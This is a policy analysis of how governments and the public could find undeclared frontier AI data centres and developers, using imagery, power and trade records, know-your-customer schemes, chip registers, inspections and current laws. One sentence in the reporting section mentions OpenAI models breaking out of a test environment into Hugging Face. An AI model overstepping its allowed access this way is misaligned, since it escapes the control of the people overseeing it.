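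An observer who searches this many sites for a few undeclared ones will get mostly false alarms, even with an accurate detector. This is known as the base-rate problem. If *n* of *N* sites are real targets, and the detector flags a share *t* of the targets and a share *f* of everything else, then:

Share of alarms that are correct = *t* × *n* ÷ (*t* × *n* + *f* × (*N* − *n*))

Suppose ten undeclared frontier AI sites exist and the detector recognises 90% of them. The table shows the results for two false-alarm rates, both invented for illustration.

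| Sites searched | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The hit rate of 90% is too optimistic for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit depends on this one analysis. They give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, so readers cannot use its results to fill in the formula.

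False alarms are tolerable if they are easy to check. A government could buy sharp satellite images of 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings for a few million dollars. But a better image of a 5 MW building still doesn't show whether the servers inside have AI chips. Somebody has to look inside or talk to a person who has, which is much harder to do a thousand times, especially abroad.

A second kind of evidence helps if its errors have different causes. Two independent tests, each with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, would both flag about eight of the ten real sites and only two or three of the other 990. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent. This seems too optimistic, since a bitcoin mine or a large ordinary data centre could trigger false alarms in both. Job advertisements or import records would be a better second test, because they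 don't depend on how much heat a building produces.

### What images and electricity records can reveal

Smaller data centres are harder to identify by sight. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, but a country has so many smaller buildings that 3% of them is still a large number.

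A data centre of about 1 MW can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, a data centre fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same equipment, and flying over the site requires permission.

Researchers disagree about how well heat would reveal a concealed site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising because AI chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, classify satellite images, including infrared ones, as only a supplement to stronger methods. They set a higher standard, that a method must work against a government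 determined to hide a violation, and they know of no way to make satellite images reliable enough to meet it. Wasil and colleagues' optimism is reasonable for unconcealed sites above 10 MW. Below that, heat has the same base-rate problem as cooling equipment, because many ordinary buildings are warm.

The power lines that supply large sites are also visible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that even free satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as these sites. A 5 MW site uses much less, so its grid connection would hardly stand out.

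Electricity records would be more informative than images of the lines. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Wasil and colleagues think an observer who knew a site's total energy use could roughly estimate how many FLOP it had performed. But other customers also draw steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills, chip factories and 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of comparable customers in the United States alone. Utilities also own these records and rarely publish them for individual customers, so a member of the public couldn't do this analysis and a foreign government would need the utility's help.

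### What trade, money and people can reveal

Every AI data centre has to receive chips, and the shipments leave records whatever the size of the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI hardware that far exceed the needs of a country's known data centres. Baker and colleagues add that data centres contain many other specialised components, so statements and documents from the suppliers of those components could also point to an unknown site.

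Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling, but trade figures alone can't prove it, because two countries' statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons. The records also don't identify who received the servers. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the largest known smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would be worth about 180,000 H100e.

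Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough public attempt to compare reported smuggling with the probable total. Allegations in indictments and press investigations add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for 89% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips, and without them the list would contain only about 30,000 H100e. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg found that import records for the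 Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed showed at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China.

There is no longer much doubt that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

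The smaller cases on Epoch AI's list matter as much as the total for identifying a developer. One involves about 5,600 H100e, slightly more than the minimum for a run like K3's. A shipment of that size is less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, so a developer could receive enough chips without noticeably changing national figures.

Chinese organisations' remote use of chips in other countries is a larger uncertainty than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. They use about 1 million of these, the largest part, remotely in other countries. These chips may well be in buildings that observers already know about, but when ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would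 say. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also produced an estimate of about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but with intervals this wide it could easily be a coincidence.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. These reports would go to governments, so the public has to rely on company accounts and news. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt, a 4.3 MW site would cost about $165 million. A private company could spend that much without publishing anything, and a large listed company could include it in its capital spending without comment.

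Specialists are harder to replace than buildings, and training a model has usually involved many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, suppliers and product staff. Outsiders can sometimes spot such a group forming when it advertises jobs, or when researchers change employers or stop publishing. This evidence can point directly to an organisation, but it is a poor guide to the scale of the work. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed, and a small team at a small site leaves fewer traces.

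### How much a determined owner could hide

All these methods work less well if the owner is trying to avoid them. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e without concealment. With concealment, they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. These estimates are informed guesses. Nobody has published a test in which one team hides a data centre and another looks for it, and Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the least studied parts of their analysis.

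Hiding a site can itself attract attention. Baker and colleagues point out that unusual construction requires specialist contractors and increases the number of people who know about it, any of whom might talk. Intelligence agencies can exploit this more easily than the public, because they can recruit a contractor or intercept messages.

Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards, so undeclared sites have been the more serious problem. The paper also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

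### DeepSeek's reported Blackwell chips

On 23 February 2026, a senior official in the Trump administration said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, which US rules barred from China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

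The Information had already reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia disputed the allegation. The two reports support each other to some extent, but all the sources were anonymous, and the official may have been relying on some of the same people. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

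If this is true, the site was about as small as a relevant site can be. "Several thousand" could mean 3,000 to 5,000 chips, which would amount to 7,500 to 12,500 H100e and need 6 to 10 MW of IT power. That is enough to complete a training run the size of K3's in 90 days. A site that small is also at or below the limit of what satellite images can reliably reveal, and other companies have data centres many times larger in the same region. Estimates of chip sales wouldn't have helped, because the chips would have been counted under the first buyer or in the "Other" category. DeepSeek didn't announce the chips, and it had an obvious reason not to.

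Journalists revealed the chips by reporting what insiders had told them. Their reports count as open-source intelligence, but someone working only from images, permits, sales figures and company statements would probably have had nothing to report in February.

The first independent public clue came in April, when DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* describes the work as managing a data centre from the project's start through construction to operation. The advertisements made the region the official had named look more credible. They didn't confirm that any Blackwells were there, because they concerned a data centre that DeepSeek was still planning, whereas the official had described one already in use. DeepSeek may have been renting space elsewhere in Inner Mongolia,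 but no public evidence shows whether it was.

The new project soon became much easier to follow. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 30 July that DeepSeek was planning a 1 GW campus in Ulanqab. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that the project would use at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips. By Liang's reported comparison of Ascends with Nvidia's chips, that would be about 100,000 H100e. A site of that size would be hard to miss in satellite images.

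An analyst who saw a huge new data centre in Ulanqab might still attribute it to the wrong company. Apple, Huawei and Alibaba have all invested in the city, and Epoch AI already lists a 221 MW site there. On 6 August 2026, Envision, a Chinese green-technology company, opened another campus there with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The analyst would need the job advertisements or the press reports to connect the data centre with DeepSeek.

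DeepSeek had been publishing strong models since at least early 2025, so none of this evidence was needed to know that it was developing advanced AI. If it had not published them and no insider had spoken to the press, the first public sign of its ambitions might have been the advertisements in April, which appeared after it had trained V4.

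## What governments would need in order to see more

SpaceX knows which customers use the chips at Colossus, and Anthropic knows what it is doing with its share. A government can require the companies to report both. Most proposals for giving governments more information rely on reporting requirements like these, but they differ in who has to report, what reporting costs and how easily someone could avoid it.

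### Customer identification

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out AI chips be required to check who their customers are, as banks must before opening an account. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose use passed a set amount of computation, keep records, and report to the US Commerce Department any customer who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then tell the provider to refuse them. The scheme would reveal users who lease data centre capacity and so can't be identified by looking up the building's owner.

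Providers already have most of the data, because they bill by the chip-hour. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 30% of peak speed. The invoice alone would show that the customer could easily have trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but could have reached 10²⁶ only by running the chips at 65% of peak speed.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could also learn to tell large training runs from inference using technical data on hardware use, without reading the customer's code. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2024, because training by reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The paper already listed evasion of this kind of classification as an unsolved problem. Providers also can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the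 customer ran a particular safety test.

A customer can also spread its work across several providers. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no provider sees its total use, and a government would have to add up their reports. When a customer rents the chips out again, the owner sees only the middleman. Developers that own their chips have no provider to report them, although both proposals leave room for covering in-house use. Customers could also move to providers in countries without a scheme. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential for this reason, and they admit that American cloud companies could lose foreign business because of oversight.

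The United States started building a scheme of this kind under an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. It required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and to report foreign training of highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The scheme left out American customers, so even in full operation it wouldn't have identified OpenAI or Anthropic.

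### Developers' reports of training runs

Only the developer can reliably say what its chips are doing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, including those they planned for the next six months. The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100e, or 42 MW of B200s. Companies would also have had to describe their security measures and the results of safety tests.

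This proposal would have come closest of the measures in this section to giving a government high visibility of American developers, because it covered their activity, scale and plans. Companies that already track their chips closely for their own planning could have complied at modest cost. But the proposal depended on the same executive order. The Commerce Department hadn't finalised it when Trump revoked the order, and it never took effect.

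If companies have no duty to report incidents, governments learn of them when the company chooses to make them public. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

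A reporting duty depends on developers knowing that the rule applies to them and reporting honestly. It also doesn't cover developers abroad, so the Commerce Department's proposal wouldn't have required DeepSeek to report, whichever chips it had.

### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would track the hardware instead of the company. The chipmaker would record the first buyer of each chip, and owners would tell the government when they later sold or moved it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that states identify existing stockpiles and make developers report how many chips they hold. It also recommends requiring new chips to prove their location before they will work.

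One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message, since no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, the distance light travels in 5 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than light, so the chip is usually closer than this limit. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location, and the method is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore is now in northern China.

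Chips that report their location would help with cases such as the chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia or a regulator could have seen where those chips were, or at least that they had stopped reporting their location.

Older chips are a harder problem, because Barnett proposes the mechanism only for the next generation. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, then a year after the requirement begins, chips sold before it would make up 40% of all compute sold to date, and after two years 16%. But the number of old chips would fall more slowly than their share, and about 5,000 H100e would be enough for a training run the size of Kimi K3's.

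Knowing where a chip is also doesn't identify who is using it. When Anthropic began using Colossus 1, the chips would have stayed where they were. And an American rule couldn't cover Huawei's chips. Barnett would restrict direct sales to small buyers and steer them to cloud services, which keep their chips in a few large buildings. That would make tracking easier but leave smaller companies more dependent on the hyperscalers.

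Foreign buyers may also object to chips that send information to their maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for location tracking. A bill introduced in Congress that May, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Barnett's paper, published a year later, still treats such checks as something governments could require.

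### Inspections

Inspectors can confirm that a declared site holds the chips its owner says it does. A few hundred inspectors could keep a permanent presence at all 96 large sites in Epoch AI's database. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants, along with tamper-proof cameras.

Counting chips wouldn't establish which model they were training. For that, inspectors would need access to the developer's records or a reliable monitoring device, and Barnett says current devices can't yet withstand attacks by a state. As a crude fallback, states could disconnect their chips from power and let a rival's inspectors check that the chips stay off, but they would also lose the chips' ordinary uses.

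Inspection is the most intrusive of these measures, and governments will resist it most at military sites. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Rivals can therefore agree to such terms, but in that case both sides already had a good idea of where the other's missiles were. That knowledge matters because inspectors who visit only declared sites won't find undeclared ones.

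Some governments have begun to consider direct access. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

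### Reports from insiders

All the reports described so far come from organisations that may prefer to leave something out. Employees can supply what their employer omitted, and insiders are sometimes the only source, as they were at first for DeepSeek's reported Blackwell chips. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times used internal emails to show that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in.

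The EU now has a Whistleblower Tool through which people who work with AI providers can confidentially report possible violations to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). California protects certain employees of frontier developers from retaliation. These measures cost very little compared with inspections.

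Insiders' reports are also unpredictable, because a government can't control when someone comes forward. An accusation may be mistaken or malicious. The people most likely to know about a secret project may work in a country whose law would punish them for speaking. Regulators can best use these reports to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to establish what is there.

### The law in December 2026

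| Rule | Who is covered | What the authorities receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP; clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Quarterly reports, including plans | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and offered in the EU | Notification; documents and model access on request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
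| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million of revenue | Safety incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Safety incidents within 72 hours; ownership details | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No computing figures among the dated commitments | Voluntary |

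The EU has the lowest threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it can cover Chinese developers too (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

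The EU AI Office first used its power to request information from AI providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhang Ying also identifies a weakness in the EU AI Act, which excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release and places its duties on companies that put a model on the market. A developer that kept its best model for internal use might therefore argue that it had nothing to notify.

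California and New York come closer to closing this gap because their laws define a frontier developer by whether it has trained a model, not whether it has released one. California's law dates from September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act six months later. Large developers must send New York a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's law does not cover a government's own project, since the text published by the New York State Senate limits "person" to nongovernmental bodies.

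New York will also have something close to a public register. Section 1428 of its business law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statement doesn't have to cover chips, training runs or data centres, but the new office that collects the statements can ask for more information.

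The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that wanted to stay off the list could afford all of these penalties, so the greater risk would be to its reputation.

As of December 2026, New York hasn't yet published its list of developers. California's law doesn't require a list, but developers identify themselves when they publish the safety frameworks it requires. The EU's list will name models, not developers. Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published a first version. It hasn't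 named all the companies it sent requests to in August.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the main federal measure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, arrange outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress. In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

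None of the dated commitments concerns cloud customers, chip locations or the size of training runs. The list of signatories is also a poor guide to who has the chips. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the companies agreed the accord but didn't sign it. A government that relied on the accord would therefore have no promise from two of the three cloud companies to which Anthropic has committed the most money.

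### Whether to regulate models or companies

Most of these laws cover developers based on the FLOP used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that coverage should depend on the company instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

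Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute has become a worse proxy for what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its performance came partly from reinforcement learning and from spending more time on each answer. Several Chinese developers have since released low-compute models, which strengthens the objection.

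Training compute is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or try a technique that turns out not to help. Regulators would have to decide whether each of these counts. If models keep learning after release, counting all the compute they use would put almost any widely used model over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit the ambiguity to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that don't improve safety.

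A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because the computation needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, according to the estimates Barnett cites. Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a model could have the same abilities and fall below the threshold. At the same time, cheaper chips bring more ordinary companies above it. A regulator can adjust the threshold, but no single value would both cover those models and exclude those companies.

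Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that a developer knows roughly how many FLOP a model will take in advance, while a company's spending is little guide to any particular model. Thresholds also cover a small company that makes one very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would leave out dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that. They are more confident about handling accounting tricks, such as splitting research spending between subsidiaries. Courts already disregard such arrangements in banking and labour law, and an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

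The table shows how far someone with only public information could apply each rule. The range for GPT-4.5 uses Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run, with 16-bit numbers and 30% of peak speed. Moonshot's range depends on how much data it used to train Kimi K3.

| Developer | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Above $1 billion of R&D a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably (0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5) | Yes ($5 billion on R&D compute in 2024) |
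| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes (5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4) | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Probably, but no disclosed figure | Almost certainly ($8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months) |
| Moonshot | Probably (1.0–4.4 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3) | Probably not | Unclear |
| Meituan | Barely (1.0 × 10²⁵ for LongCat 2.0) | Probably not | Unclear |
| Z.ai | No estimate | No estimate | Unclear ($216 million on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025) |

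The compute threshold is easiest to check for open-weight developers, which publish the size of their models and sometimes the amount of training data, but American regulators have the least power over most of these developers. For closed models, public estimates of training compute can be too uncertain to show whether they exceed the threshold. This is the case for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI is one of the most closely studied companies in the world.

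Estimates of how many chips a company owns also don't show whether it has trained a model above a compute threshold. Running at 30% of peak speed for a year, about 530 H100e could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, and 5,300 could perform 10²⁶. Any company with a modest data centre could therefore have crossed the EU's threshold.

The spending rule is easier to apply to the largest developers, whose budgets are so far above $1 billion that even a large estimation error wouldn't matter, than to those near the threshold, especially private companies. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 H100e for a year. If a development programme like K3's needs 25,000 to 50,000 H100e for a year, as Cunningham's estimate implies, the compute would cost about $440 million to $880 million. Outsiders couldn't tell whether salaries and other research brought Moonshot's total spending above $1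 billion, though they could.

On this test, the entity rule is better at identifying the well-known developers, while the EU's threshold is better at catching the followers. The two American state laws combine both ideas but apply their heavier duties only to companies that pass both thresholds, so those duties miss any company that falls below either one. A company with billions in revenue and a very capable model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside the laws altogether. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would do better to cover any company that passes either threshold, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention.

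### Burden, secrecy and security

Companies object that reporting takes time and money, but the burden is small for the largest. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms at the American frontier, and New York plans to charge its large developers for the cost of the office that oversees them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also covers smaller companies. By Denain and Wu's formula, a training run of that size costs about $26 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. One notification is a small burden for a company that can spend this amount, but the Act's other duties for such models are more demanding.

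Trade secrets are a better objection, because the size and date of a training run would interest competitors. The usual reply is that developers can give this information to the regulator without publishing it. New York lets developers redact published reports and submit their internal-risk summaries confidentially. The state's own annual report, from 2028, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. This lets the regulator see more, but outsiders can't check whether it is doing its job.

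Cloud customers' main worry is privacy. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme doesn't require trading away privacy, since providers already know how much compute each customer uses. But the government would learn things about a company's plans that it doesn't know today. A high threshold limits the harm by leaving out nearly every customer. Heim and colleagues also hope that "confidential computing", which lets a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest, will eventually allow more detailed checks.

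A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets, which matters if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as in Barnett and Scher's scenario. The register would add little danger for sites such as Abilene, because Epoch AI already publishes the address and an estimate of the power. The danger is greater for small or military sites, and for details that images don't show, such as which building holds the most important models. Governments can keep the register secret, but a single file containing every location would be very valuable to a spy. It would be safer to publish the names of developers, as New York will, and to split the list of sites into parts, with few people able to see all of them.

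Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are, as a step towards trusting each other's declarations. This would reveal little, because each can already see the other's largest sites in satellite images.

### Choosing whom to ask and checking the answers

Even a government with all these powers has to decide which companies to question first, and public estimates of chip ownership are a good guide. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that asked those seven companies to name their largest customers would have found OpenAI and Anthropic. It could then have asked both developers about their training runs.

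For smaller developers, published models are a better starting point than data centres. If Meituan offered LongCat 2.0 in the EU without notifying the Commission, the public estimate that its training used just above 10²⁵ FLOP would justify a request for information. The Act also allows the Commission to designate a model without a notification from the developer, including after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, so an outside estimate could start the process.

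Public evidence can also expose a false declaration if the declared figure is far enough from the true one. If satellite images suggest that a site has 500,000 H100e, the factor-of-1.6 error calculated for a typical site gives an 80% range of about 310,000 to 800,000. A declaration of 150,000 would fall well below that range, and the owner would need to explain it. A declaration of 350,000 would fall within the range even if the true number was 500,000, and the undeclared 150,000 H100e would be enough to train Grok 4 in about two months.

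Checking reports against each other would catch smaller lies. Nvidia's reported sales should match the chip owners' registers, and SpaceX and Anthropic should report the same figure for the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Several companies would have to give the same false account to hide 150,000 chips. Satellite images would remain useful as a check because none of those companies controls them.

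Governments also need evidence about countries that won't let inspectors in. Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies and records of chip shipments as partial substitutes for inspections at sensitive sites. Epoch AI uses the same methods, with the same errors, although intelligence agencies can add their own sources. This evidence would be enough to challenge a government that declared no large AI data centres while building one the size of Abilene, but not to rule out that a government had left a few 5 MW buildings undeclared.
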